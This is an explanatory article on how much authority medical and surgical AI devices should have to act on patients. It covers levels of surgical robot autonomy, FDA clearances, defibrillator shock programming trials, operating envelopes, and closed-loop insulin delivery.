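# When medical and surgical AI may act on patients: authority, limits and evidence

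## How AI systems act on patients today

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that turns data about a patient, such as a scan, a heart trace or a glucose reading, into something a clinician or a machine can use. Much of it only advises. For example, a program marks a suspicious spot on an image, and a radiologist decides what to do about it. Other software guides a surgeon who is moving a robotic tool, by steadying the motion or resisting when the tool nears a boundary. A smaller group of machines acts on its own, such as an insulin pump that adjusts its own delivery and changes a patient's blood sugar at night, when no one in the house is awake.

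AI systems differ in whether a person can stop an error before it harms a patient. Bad advice causes harm only if someone follows it, and a surgeon can pull against a bad nudge. When a machine acts on its own, people notice an error only after it has reached the patient.

Regulators do not always draw the line here. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts a device as autonomous if it performs tasks or makes decisions with limited or no human intervention. In a set of slides, FDA gives as examples insulin pumps and implanted cardiac devices that detect and correct abnormal rhythms, but also imaging software that only helps to identify abnormalities. A more recent proposal separates these cases better. In August 2026, FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public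 Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the proposal ranks what a device does on a scale from giving information to acting autonomously, and combines that ranking with how much harm a wrong output could cause.

### Terms for a machine that acts

The insulin pump is a closed-loop system, a device that measures the patient, calculates a response and delivers it with no human step in between. A sensor reads the glucose level, a program works out a dose, the pump delivers it, and the next reading restarts the cycle.

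Authority to act is permission for a system to carry out a stated action on a patient, given by a named person or body that can withdraw it. This permission is specific to the action and separate from the ability to perform it, so a robot may have authority to mill a knee joint but not to operate on a hip, even if the same arm could do both.

A system's authority to act on patients needs written limits, called its operating envelope. The envelope lists the permitted patients, tasks and input conditions, the limits on the system's actions, and the required staffing. For a bone-milling robot, it might specify the joint, the scan quality the plan requires, the volume of bone the cutter may enter, and the surgeon who must be watching.

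A patient or a sensor will eventually fall outside those limits. The fallback state is what the system does then, or when it fails, such as stopping, holding still or returning to a preset dose. The right choice depends on the treatment. A surgical arm can usually hold still for a minute, but if an insulin pump stopped, a patient with diabetes would be left without insulin, so a preset rate is a more sensible fallback for the pump.

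### Six levels of autonomy

A level of autonomy measures how much of a task a machine decides and performs, from 0 (the human does everything) to 5 (the machine does everything). Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed the scale in *Medical robotics* as "one possible framework", after noting that self-driving cars had defined levels and medical robots had none.

An international technical report on medical electrical equipment divides autonomy into four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists as generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. At higher levels of autonomy, the machine performs more of these functions. The table uses the level definitions of Yang and colleagues. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) classified the devices shown at Levels 2 and 3 in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*,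 using a closely related scale.

| Level | What the machine does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the user's commands, perhaps scaling large hand movements down to small ones | Decides and directs every movement | The da Vinci, which a surgeon steers from a console |
| 1, robot assistance | Gives mechanical guidance or support | Keeps continuous control | A surgical robot with "virtual fixtures", software boundaries that constrain the tool |
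| 2, task autonomy | Performs a specific task once a human starts it | Specifies the task, watches, intervenes if needed | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet along a planned map |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a strategy and carries it out | Selects or approves the strategy | TSolution One, which plans a joint operation from the patient's anatomy and mills the bone |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and performs the procedure | Supervises, as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee | No FDA-cleared surgical robot in the 2024 review |
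| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | None |

At Level 1 the surgeon's hand drives every movement, while at Level 2 the surgeon gives a discrete command, such as "place a running suture here", and the machine makes the movements. From Level 3 upwards the machine also contributes to the plan, so a surgeon who approves a plan for milling a femur may be approving an option that she did not think of and cannot easily check.

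A robot's level of autonomy does not measure how dangerous it is. Lee and colleagues point out that risk depends on the procedure. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about setting, noting that a Level 3 robot raises very different problems when helping someone at home than when used in an operating theatre.

### What FDA has cleared

The best count of surgical robots by capability comes from the 2024 review. Lee and colleagues searched FDA's records of 510(k) clearances (for devices that resemble one already on the market) and De Novo decisions (for devices with no such predecessor) from January 2015 to December 2023, along with the agency's register of device identifiers. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand and found 49 distinct robots after grouping versions of the same machine. The team graded each robot by its highest capability, using FDA's summary documents and the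 manufacturers' websites.

Of the 49 robots, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. None reached Level 4 or Level 5.

The robots at Level 3 do narrow jobs. TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip implants while the surgeon watches. Mona Lisa proposes where to take samples from a prostate and positions the needle guide. ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplant. At Level 2, besides AquaBeam, the review lists a laparoscopic robot that moves its own camera, a catheter robot with a set of automated movements, and a hand-held knee tool that compensates for the surgeon's hand.

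The clearance dates only modestly support the trend toward greater autonomy that Lee and colleagues see in these data. FDA first cleared two of the Level 3 robots in 2011 and TSolution One in 2015, and Yang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that some devices had already reached Level 3. The growth since then was at Level 2, where three of the four robots date from 2017 or later, but three robots are weak evidence of a trend.

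Most of the autonomy in the review comes from closed-loop control, an older engineering method, rather than from machine learning. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and neither was at Level 3. Makers advertised such features in three more, though the FDA summaries do not mention them. TSolution One acts on bone with no reported machine learning. Whether a robot uses machine learning may matter little to the patient, but it affects what a hospital should ask to see, because a learned model can go wrong in ways its makers did not write down. Clinical test data accompanied all three Level 3 robots, three of the four at Level 2, and 13 of the 42 at Level 1.

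Other accounts differ, mostly because of how they define the levels. Lee and colleagues place teleoperation, in which a surgeon steers the instruments from a console, at Level 1, while Yang and colleagues place it at Level 0. Under Yang and colleagues' older definition, the da Vinci and its teleoperated rivals would all drop one level. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, repeats Lee and colleagues' count correctly but wrongly describes the three Level 3 robots as able to suture or manipulate tissue by themselves. *Surgery 4.0*, also from 2026, places robotic bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery and radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. Lee and colleagues excluded radiation systems because they need no incision. In all three procedures, the clinician sets or approves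 the plan and the machine executes it, which is Level 2 or 3 under Yang and colleagues' definitions.

Robot-assisted surgery in hospitals has not reached Level 4, although Jacobs (2026), a senior trauma surgeon, writes that it "has reached Level 4" in his opinion piece *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*. He takes his levels from Yang and colleagues but names no cleared device at that level. He probably has in mind the autonomous gallbladder removal he mentions earlier in the piece, which researchers carried out on experimental tissue.

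The review's count ends in December 2023, and FDA has cleared more robots since. LEM Surgical (2026) announced a second clearance for its spine robot, Dynamis, in June 2026. The company calls the robot humanoid because its arms are mounted on a structure resembling an upper torso; one arm can steady a vertebra while the other works. In July, Momentis Surgical (2026) announced that surgeons could now use its Anovo robot through several small incisions, in addition to a single incision or the vagina. Company announcements are unlikely to discuss a product's weaknesses, but neither company claims that its robot makes medical decisions. The new clearances expand what surgeons can do with a robot but do not raise the highest level of autonomy the review found.

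### Remote control and autonomy in late 2026

Much of the news about robotic surgery in 2026 concerns remote operations. *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (Kelly, 2026) describes companies preparing for operations in which the surgeon is often hundreds of miles from the patient. Jacobs cites a surgeon in London who removed the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away. That operation was Level 0 on the scale of Yang and colleagues because a surgeon directed the instruments, although to a visitor in the theatre the machine would have seemed to be operating alone. Remote surgery adds risks such as delay and lost connection, but it transfers no decisions from the surgeon to the machine.

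Remote operation and automation can occur together. The operator of CorPath GRX, the catheter robot that Lee and colleagues put at Level 2, uses a joystick at a remote workstation, but the robot also performs some movements automatically. A buyer therefore has to ask both where the operator sits and which movements the operator makes.

The humanoid operations of 2026 show how easily teleoperation can be confused with autonomy. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, July 2026) describes using a commercially available humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. One senior surgeon did all the console work, using hand controls and a headset that showed the view from a camera inside the animal. Software translated the surgeon's hand movements into movements of the robot's wrists and kept the instruments pivoting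 at the incision, but it did not choose any of the cuts. The title of UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* correctly describes the robots as teleoperated.

People also did much of the work at the bedside. The team clipped each gallbladder's duct and artery by hand with ordinary laparoscopic tools because no clip applier fitted the robot. A human assistant held the camera and pulled tissue aside, except for a short time in the first operation when a second humanoid did so. When the robot's base drifted or an instrument behaved unexpectedly, the team used a simple fallback that people controlled. They paused, held the instruments in a stable position and checked the system before continuing. The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first case and 32 in the second. The second case also involved minor bile spillage and some bleeding from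 the liver bed.

This is a real engineering result, with clear limits. In bench tests, the instrument tip strayed by about 1.3 mm on straight lines but by about 10 mm on circles, where established surgical robots manage roughly 1 mm. Two pigs and one surgeon are too few to establish safety, and the experiment did not test whether a robot can judge anything. *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026) is explicit about that last limit in its own study of a teleoperated humanoid, which tested whether the robot's body was suitable while the operator did the thinking.

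*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) is broadly right that surgeons still control operations in hospitals as of late 2026, provided that "control" includes approving a plan and watching a machine cut bone. FDA's vocabulary reflects an earlier stage of the technology. A 2015 FDA discussion paper, carried by FDAnews (2015), avoided the word "robot" on the grounds that no product then on the market performed minimally invasive surgical tasks autonomously. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* still uses the term "robotically-assisted" for devices that the surgeon uses to control and move the instruments.

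That may change. In September 2026 the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit, and it has scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December on devices with autonomous or remote capabilities (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The US government is also funding research through a programme at ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, that aims to speed the development of autonomous surgical robots (Wachs, 2026, *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*). Participants in the workshop Wachs describes, however, expected autonomy in medicine to arrive in increments and around people.

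### Four permissions

An action on a patient normally needs four permissions. In the United States they work roughly as follows.

- FDA permits a company to sell the device for a stated use.
- A state licenses the clinician to practise medicine. A surgeon who operates across a state line needs a licence there too, as Jacobs notes, which is one reason remote surgery is legally awkward.
- The hospital decides which of its clinicians may use the device, and for which procedures.
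- The patient consents to the treatment.

None of these is enough on its own. FDA clearance of a bone-milling robot does not entitle a particular surgeon to use it, and even a fully credentialed surgeon may not use it on a patient who has refused.

The arrangement depends on a licensed person making the medical decisions and a device helping to carry them out. The FDA regulates devices and leaves the regulation of medical practice to others. Robots at Levels 2 and 3 fit this arrangement because the surgeon decides which automated action or plan goes ahead, but a machine that decides on the treatment does not. Yang and colleagues argue that a robot at Level 5, and possibly at Level 4, is practising medicine as well as being a medical device. Reviewing it as a device would show whether it works as its maker claims, but it would be making medical judgements without the licence that is supposed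 to certify competence to make them.

They suggest that FDA certify the safety of the robot's design and that the medical profession license the "robotic surgeon" much as it licenses human ones. Examining a robot would be easier than disciplining it. A board can punish a surgeon by suspending their licence, but a robot has no career to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on its manufacturer, the hospital or a supervising doctor. Jacobs is right that nobody has settled which.

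Some medical devices have long acted on patients without a person approving each action. An insulin pump chooses doses all night, and an implanted defibrillator delivers shocks on its own. No one proposes to license either device, but a doctor has diagnosed the disease, chosen the device and set the range within which it works. The device decides only how much treatment to give or when. The difficulty begins when software chooses the treatment itself or, as in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, decides whether it should continue.

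## Deciding which actions a system may take without waiting for a clinician

Most devices that act on patients can take several actions, some of which are much safer to delegate than others. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device under the skin that monitors the heartbeat, usually through a wire inside the heart. It can record a fast rhythm, interrupt it with a short burst of rapid pacing, or deliver a high-energy shock. Recording does no harm, but a shock is painful and cannot be undone. A hospital should therefore decide, for a stated group of patients, whether the device may take each action alone, rather than give one answer for the whole device.

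### Four questions about an action

1. Can anyone undo the harm? This means the harm from a wrong action, including a correct treatment given to the wrong patient.
2. How soon must someone act? The answer depends on where the patient is. A slow bleed that can wait for a surgeon in a hospital may not be able to wait on a ship.
3. Will an error show while there is still time to correct it? Too much insulin shows up as a falling glucose reading, but cancer left behind after an operation may stay hidden for months.
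4. Can a person take over in time? Takeover means that a clinician assumes control from a system that is acting. The clinician has to be present, alert and able to do the job by hand. Even then, as Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, an FDA presentation, warns, a machine may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it.

A system should wait for a clinician by default, because asking has little downside when there is time. Acting without waiting can be justified only when the action is urgent and delay would harm patients more than the system's mistakes would, or when those mistakes would be small, visible and easy to correct. In the second case, asking every time would add work but very little safety.

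The questions about visibility and takeover need to be answered together, because a clinician can correct an error only if she can both see it and take over. A surgeon at the bedside may be unable to see the error, and an alarm may sound when no one is in the room to respond.

### How a defibrillator detects a dangerous rhythm

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and the patient collapses within seconds. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) notes that the rhythm is generally incompatible with sustained circulation without treatment. A doctor will rarely be close enough to respond in time, so an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) that had to wait for a doctor's approval would be nearly useless.

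Other fast rhythms make the decision harder. Ventricular tachycardia also starts in the lower chambers, but it is more organised than ventricular fibrillation. Some patients tolerate it, and some episodes stop by themselves, but others turn into fibrillation. Fast rhythms from the upper chambers, most often atrial fibrillation, seldom need an emergency shock. The ICD has to distinguish these rhythms using only electrical signals.

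An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) first checks the heart rate by measuring the interval between beats. Dividing 60,000 by that interval in milliseconds gives the rate in beats per minute, so an interval of 300 milliseconds means 200 beats per minute. A clinician programs one or more rate zones, each with its own treatment. According to *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, that company's devices keep the 10 most recent intervals and classify each as fast or slow against the zone's threshold.

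The fast rhythm must also last. A common setting requires 30 of the last 40 heartbeats to be fast. At 200 beats per minute, 30 beats take nine seconds, and many episodes end before then.

If the rhythm is fast enough for long enough, the device can run further checks before treating it. Fleeman and Aleong (2019), in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, describe the main ones:

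- Onset: ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly, while a heart that is responding to exercise speeds up gradually.
- Stability: ventricular tachycardia is usually regular, and atrial fibrillation is not.
- Shape: a beat that starts in the lower chambers produces a different electrical trace from a normal one. Medtronic's devices store a template of the patient's normal beat and withhold treatment if at least three of the last eight beats match it.

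Stricter checks prevent more wrong shocks, at the cost of missing more dangerous rhythms. In the fastest zone, devices typically skip these checks.

Clinicians already use heart-rate zones to set what an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) may do at different heart rates. At the hospital in *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, ICDs record rhythms between 170 and 200 beats per minute but do not treat them. They treat rhythms above 200 after about nine seconds, and those above 250 sooner because the patient's circulation may be failing.

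### What a wrong shock does

An "inappropriate" shock is one that the ICD delivers when the patient has no dangerous ventricular rhythm. Atrial fibrillation and other fast rhythms from the heart's upper chambers cause most of these shocks, while broken wires and electrical interference cause others. The patient is often awake, and Fleeman and Aleong describe the experience as extremely uncomfortable and sometimes traumatic. In one cohort they cite, doctors performed coronary angiography, an invasive X-ray test of the heart's arteries, on 51% of patients after an inappropriate shock.

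Inappropriate shocks may shorten life, but this is less certain. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* suggests they could do so by weakening the heart muscle, setting off a new arrhythmia or causing a clot. In a cohort that Fleeman and Aleong review, one inappropriate shock was associated with a 1.6-fold risk of death and five with a 3.7-fold risk. But a failing heart is also more prone to the rhythms that trigger inappropriate shocks, so the patients who received them may simply have been sicker.

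Shocks caused by a broken wire, or lead, help to show whether the electricity or the underlying disease causes the harm, because a lead can break in a patient whose heart is relatively healthy. A study of 1,411 patients found no effect on mortality from shocks caused by lead failure, whereas repeated shocks due to atrial fibrillation were associated with a worse prognosis. If the electricity itself caused most of the harm, the patients with lead failure should also have died more often, unless there were too few of them for the difference to show. Fleeman and Aleong think these findings may support the view that the underlying disease is the cause.

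Inappropriate shocks from implantable defibrillators have become less common. They affected 13% to 17% of patients in the large early trials, while a later meta-analysis of 16 trials found a rate of 6.4% a year and falling. Some groups still fare worse: in *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, 22% of the patients received at least one inappropriate shock, though the number dropped quickly after doctors raised the heart-rate thresholds and lengthened detection times.

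### The MADIT-RIT trial

For years cardiologists programmed ICDs to act fast. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they believed low rate thresholds and short detection times were necessary to prevent sudden death, and they accepted the extra wrong shocks these settings caused.

MADIT-RIT, published in 2012, tested that belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three ways of programming an ICD. All were receiving the device for primary prevention, meaning they were at risk of a lethal rhythm but had not yet had one. The programs differed in how long the ICD waited before treating a rhythm at each rate.

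| Programming | 170–199 beats per minute | 200–249 beats per minute | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The main outcome was a patient's first inappropriate therapy, either a shock or a burst of pacing. Over an average of 1.4 years, its rate was 79% lower with high-rate programming and 76% lower with delayed programming than with conventional programming. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference.

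The death rate was also 55% lower in the high-rate arm (hazard ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85). It was 44% lower in the delayed arm, but the confidence interval (0.30 to 1.02) just includes no effect.

The result on deaths needs more caution than the result on inappropriate therapy. Death was not the trial's primary outcome, the confidence intervals are wide, and Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, paid for the study. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the findings hypothesis-generating. It also noted that patients in the new arms received less appropriate therapy without doing worse, which suggests that many of the slower ventricular rhythms would have stopped untreated. The summary raises the possibility that the pacing bursts themselves cause harm. If so, fewer shocks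 may not be the main reason fewer patients died.

The trial supports waiting whatever the mechanism, because it compared whole programming policies and counted every death under each. Another randomised trial, ADVANCE III, also supports waiting. It compared a requirement of 30 fast intervals out of 40 with one of 18 out of 24, and the longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks without making patients faint more often.

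### Later guidance, and the patients it missed

Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy" in an editorial on MADIT-RIT (quoted by Stuart in *AHA*). He accepted that ICDs would then systematically miss some important arrhythmias. An international consensus statement followed in 2015, and the *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues) revised its settings for each manufacturer.

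For a patient with no history of ventricular tachycardia, the update gives two options for Boston Scientific devices, both close to the experimental arms of the trial. The ICD can be set to treat rates of at least 200 beats per minute after 2.5 seconds, or rates of at least 185 after 12 seconds, with the wait cut to five seconds at 250 or above. Medtronic devices are set to treat when 30 of 40 intervals are at 188 beats per minute or faster.

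Many ICDs do not follow this guidance. In *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, Saleh, Arnold and colleagues found that 68.7% of 1,815 devices implanted in European patients with heart failure between 2018 and 2022 fell short of the restrictive standard. Factory settings may be part of the reason. Both Boston Scientific options differ from the factory settings, so a clinic has to reprogram the device to use either one.

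There is also evidence that restrictive settings have killed people. *Failure to treat life threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias* (2017) describes 10 patients at four institutions whose ICDs were working normally but did not treat ventricular fibrillation in time. Five died, four needed a shock from an external defibrillator, and a late shock from the ICD saved one. In nine of the ten, the fibrillation never met the programmed criteria. Seven of those nine had a rate threshold that followed the general recommendations but that no published trial had tested in their manufacturer's devices. A threshold that was safe in one company's ICD prevented timely treatment when combined with another company's rules, such as those for deciding when an episode had ended.

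Doctors collected these ten cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often such failures happen. Stiles and colleagues argue that such cases attract too much attention, because a failure to treat leaves a detailed record, while a patient whom the settings spare a needless shock never knows it. They therefore give more weight to randomised trials and large registries than to case reports.

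That is a sound rule, but it depends on someone reading the record. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, by Monkhouse and colleagues, shows that usually nobody reads it when a patient with an ICD dies. Their hospital, Barts in London, found no missed arrhythmias in a 2020 review of 849 patients with restrictive settings. It has since learned of six patients who died unexpectedly without an appropriate shock, but only because their devices happened to transmit data after death. The paper also cites a re-analysis of another trial, in which six of the 24 ICDs that investigators examined after a sudden death had responded unsatisfactorily.

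These numbers are small, and hospitals tend to examine devices that already look suspicious. They do not overturn MADIT-RIT, in which fewer patients died in the high-rate arm even with deaths from missed arrhythmias included. But because of them, a clinic should not assume the same benefit from settings that no trial has tested in that make of device.

### Five actions compared

The defibrillator is an unusually clear case because urgency settles most of it. The table puts its shock beside four other actions.

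| Action | Can anyone undo the harm? | How soon must someone act? | Will an error show in time? | Can a person take over in time? | May the system act without waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator shock | No | Almost at once, in ventricular fibrillation | No, the shock is over in an instant | No | Yes, above a set rate and after a set delay |
| Small insulin dose | Usually, with sugar | Within minutes to hours | Usually, if the glucose sensor works | Yes, if the patient or a carer is awake | Yes, up to a limit on the dose |
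| Prescription renewal | Often, by stopping the drug, but some side effects last | Usually within days | Only if someone checks on the patient | Yes, until the patient takes the drug | Only for low-risk drugs, with recent checks on record |
| Clipping a duct | Sometimes, until someone cuts the duct | The surgeon usually has time to look again | Only if someone recognises the wrong duct before the cut | Yes, before the clip closes | No, a surgeon confirms the duct first |
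| Cut beside a tumour | No | The surgeon can usually pause | Often not, because a pathologist examines the edges later | Between cuts, but hardly during one | No, a surgeon approves the path first |

Deciding whether a system may act alone requires a precise description of the action. "Clipping a duct" during gallbladder removal covers at least three steps: identifying the duct, closing a clip on it and cutting it. The worst mistake happens at the first step, when someone mistakes the main bile duct for the small one that drains the gallbladder. A surgeon can sometimes remove a misplaced clip, but she cannot reverse a cut. A hospital could reasonably let a robot close the clip once a surgeon has confirmed the duct, and still require her to approve the cut.

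The insulin row also depends on the dose, so the permission has to specify the amount. Sugar corrects a small excess, but a very large dose given at night could kill the patient before anyone woke up.

### When the answers conflict

An action that is both urgent and irreversible gets opposite answers from the questions about time and harm. A little arithmetic shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the rhythm is lethal, *L* the harm of leaving a lethal rhythm untreated, and *W* the harm of a needless shock. If shocks work, a shock does less harm on average than no shock when

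*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*L* + *W*).

Suppose that an untreated lethal rhythm is 100 times as bad as a needless shock. If an ICD had to decide immediately, it should shock whenever the chance of a lethal rhythm exceeded about 1%. Cardiologists used to reason roughly this way, which favoured the older programming that delivered shocks quickly. But the ICD can also wait a few more seconds and check again. Harmless episodes tend to stop in that time, so those that remain are more likely to be lethal, while a patient in fibrillation loses only seconds. The right delay depends on how fast harmless episodes end and how fast patients deteriorate, both of which have to be estimated from patient data.

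To settle the conflict, a trial should compare policies and count harm from acting and from not acting on the same scale, preferably as deaths from any cause. Counting only wrong shocks would favour a defibrillator that never fires. A count of successful shocks would overstate their benefit because, as De Sensi and colleagues stress, stopping an arrhythmia does not prove that the patient would have died of it.

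A smaller, reversible action can sometimes remove the conflict without a trial. If an artery starts to bleed during an operation, a robot might press on it and call the surgeon. Pressing gives the surgeon time to respond and avoids the lasting damage that a misplaced permanent clip would do. The wearable defibrillator, a vest for patients at temporary risk, uses a similar idea. It warns the wearer before it fires, and a conscious wearer can hold off the shock by pressing buttons. In a European registry of 781 patients that De Sensi and colleagues discuss, 22 patients held off 47 shocks this way. In 24 of those episodes, the device had correctly detected a sustained ventricular tachycardia, but the patient was well enough to refuse the shock. A patient in ventricular fibrillation soon loses consciousness and can't press the buttons, so the device delivers the urgent shock.

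Prescription renewal creates a different conflict, because each renewal is easy to reverse but an error can go unnoticed through many of them. A drug that slowly damages the kidneys, for example, may cause no symptoms for a year. A scheduled blood test would reveal the damage, so the software should not renew the prescription if the result is overdue. If no test or examination would reveal the harm in time, a clinician should decide whether to renew, even though the decision is not urgent.

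### Where no clinician is available

Waiting is unsafe for some patients, though the discussion so far treats it as the safe default. If the nearest surgeon is a day away, requiring the machine to wait for one effectively leaves the patient untreated. Agler lists wider access to care among the potential benefits of autonomy: AI-guided devices could bring specialist care to remote places and military posts without expert clinicians, and self-adjusting ventilators could let each caregiver manage more patients during a pandemic. People who set limits on machines rarely see the patients who die without one, whereas a machine's error harms an identifiable patient and is investigated.

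The argument is right that a machine in a remote clinic should be judged against what would otherwise happen to the patient, not against a specialist who is not there. Without the machine, the patient may be treated by a nurse, have to make a long journey or get no treatment.

A shortage of clinicians makes an autonomous robot more attractive, but it also removes the people who would rescue a patient from the robot's mistakes. Suppose a robot could take out a gallbladder in a clinic with no surgeon. If it cut the wrong duct or tore an artery, no one there could open the abdomen and repair the damage. Most patients with gallstones can survive a journey to a hospital instead. The shock from an implanted defibrillator is different because nobody could take over in time even in a city, so its safety doesn't depend on having a doctor nearby.

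A lack of clinicians justifies letting a machine act without one when the patient will probably suffer serious harm before any clinician can help, even by telephone or video, and when evidence from similar places shows that the machine does better than the care available there. That evidence has to include what happened to patients after the machine failed and only local staff could help them. Results from a teaching hospital, where a surgeon stood ready to step in, would not be enough.

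Even when waiting could harm a patient, a clinician's absence supports only the smallest action that covers the gap. For example, a patient with epilepsy may run out of tablets on Friday when their doctor is away until Monday. Stopping the drug suddenly could bring on seizures, so there is a good case for letting software renew three days' supply, but not a year's, because the doctor will be back on Monday. A hospital that has cut its own night staff has a weaker case for letting software act, because it could end the shortage by hiring someone.

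## Writing the operating envelope: the limits within which a system may act

When a hospital lets a system take an action alone, it must write down the conditions under which the system may do so. This operating envelope works only if two people reading it would agree on whether a given patient falls within it. For a defibrillator, one condition is a heart rate, which the device can measure. Most conditions are harder to define. If the envelope says "healthy adults", each nurse has to decide who is healthy, and if it says "a good signal", what counts as good depends on the software.

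### The parts of an envelope

An operating envelope sets limits on patients, tasks, inputs, actions and staffing. It must also specify the equipment that has to be present, the monitor that detects when the system has left those limits, and the fallback state the system then enters.

Eligibility depends on more than diagnosis. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that device makers also state patients' other illnesses, the conditions that rule the device out, and the place of use. It also asks them to identify where the device departs from ordinary care. A clinician adjusting a drug usually assesses the whole patient, while the device may rely on a single measurement. If the clinician would have noticed something the device cannot measure, the envelope must either exclude the patients it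 affects or assign someone to watch for it.

The permitted task depends partly on what else is happening to the patient. Suppose one closed loop controls blood pressure with a drug while another controls the depth of anaesthesia. Anaesthetics lower blood pressure, so the first loop will keep reacting to the second, and an envelope written for either loop alone does not cover the two running together.

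Limits on input quality are hard to set because a sensor often measures a stand-in for the quantity that matters. A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, estimates the oxygen in arterial blood without sampling it. The estimate can be less accurate at low oxygen levels, where a mistake would do the most harm. The envelope should therefore specify the range over which the stand-in is reliable and what the system does when a reading is missing or noisy.

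A limit on each dose gives little protection without a limit on the total. An insulin pump allowed to give up to 0.5 units every five minutes could give 48 units over eight hours of sleep, about as much as many adults with type 1 diabetes use in a whole day. FDA asks makers of drug-delivery devices to describe how the design complies with the drug's labelling, for example on maximum rate and cumulative amount. It also warns that if doctors tested a dosing rule by adjusting a drip once an hour, a program that applies the same rule more often may produce a different treatment.

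For the monitor and the fallback, the most practical checklist is the University of York's *Handling change during operation*, a guide for healthcare organisations. It separates soft limits, which a system may cross but which warn that a handover is coming, from hard limits, which it must never cross. It also divides the fallback into a transfer state and a safe state. The transfer state covers the period while a clinician is taking over, when the system might carry on, hold its output steady or return to its last safe output. The envelope must specify how long this state may last. The safe state covers what the system does after giving up control, such as switching off or standing by. The guide also calls for rules on when the system may restart, and for a log that lets the clinician quickly see what has happened.

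Either the system or an independent part of the care arrangements can monitor whether the system is within its limits. Self-monitoring is cheaper, but if a program's assessment of the patient is wrong, its check on its own limits will probably be wrong too. An independent measurement is worth paying for wherever that mistake could kill the patient.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated pump supplies it in a cycle that repeats about every five minutes.

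1. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level. It measures the fluid between the cells, which lags a few minutes behind the blood.
2. The program checks that a usable reading has arrived.
3. It predicts where glucose is heading, allowing for insulin that the pump has already given and that is still working.
4. It compares the prediction with a target and calculates a dose.
5. It cuts the dose back if it exceeds a cap.
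6. The pump delivers the insulin, and later readings show the effect.

The caps matter because insulin injected under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. A program that gave more insulin after every high reading would pile up doses and then drive glucose far too low.

Control-IQ, a program for Tandem insulin pumps, combines these limits. The original version predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the prediction fell below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose, the pump suspended its background insulin. If the prediction rose above 180 mg/dL, the program could add a correction dose of 60% of the calculated amount, up to 6 units, at most once an hour. After 20 minutes without sensor readings, the program stopped adjusting insulin and the pump returned to the background rates that the patient and clinician had programmed.

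Those preset rates suit an ordinary day but may be too high for someone who has just been running, so the fallback also needs an alarm and a person to hear it. At home, the required staffing includes the patient or a carer, who must listen for the alarm and also enter meals into the program, because insulin is late if it is given only after a sensor detects the meal.

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 patients to Control-IQ, a closed-loop system, and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. Patients on the closed loop spent 71% of their time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, up from 61% before the trial, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell by 0.88 percentage points relative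 to the comparison group, or about 13 minutes a day. Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose. One patient on the closed loop developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by too little insulin.

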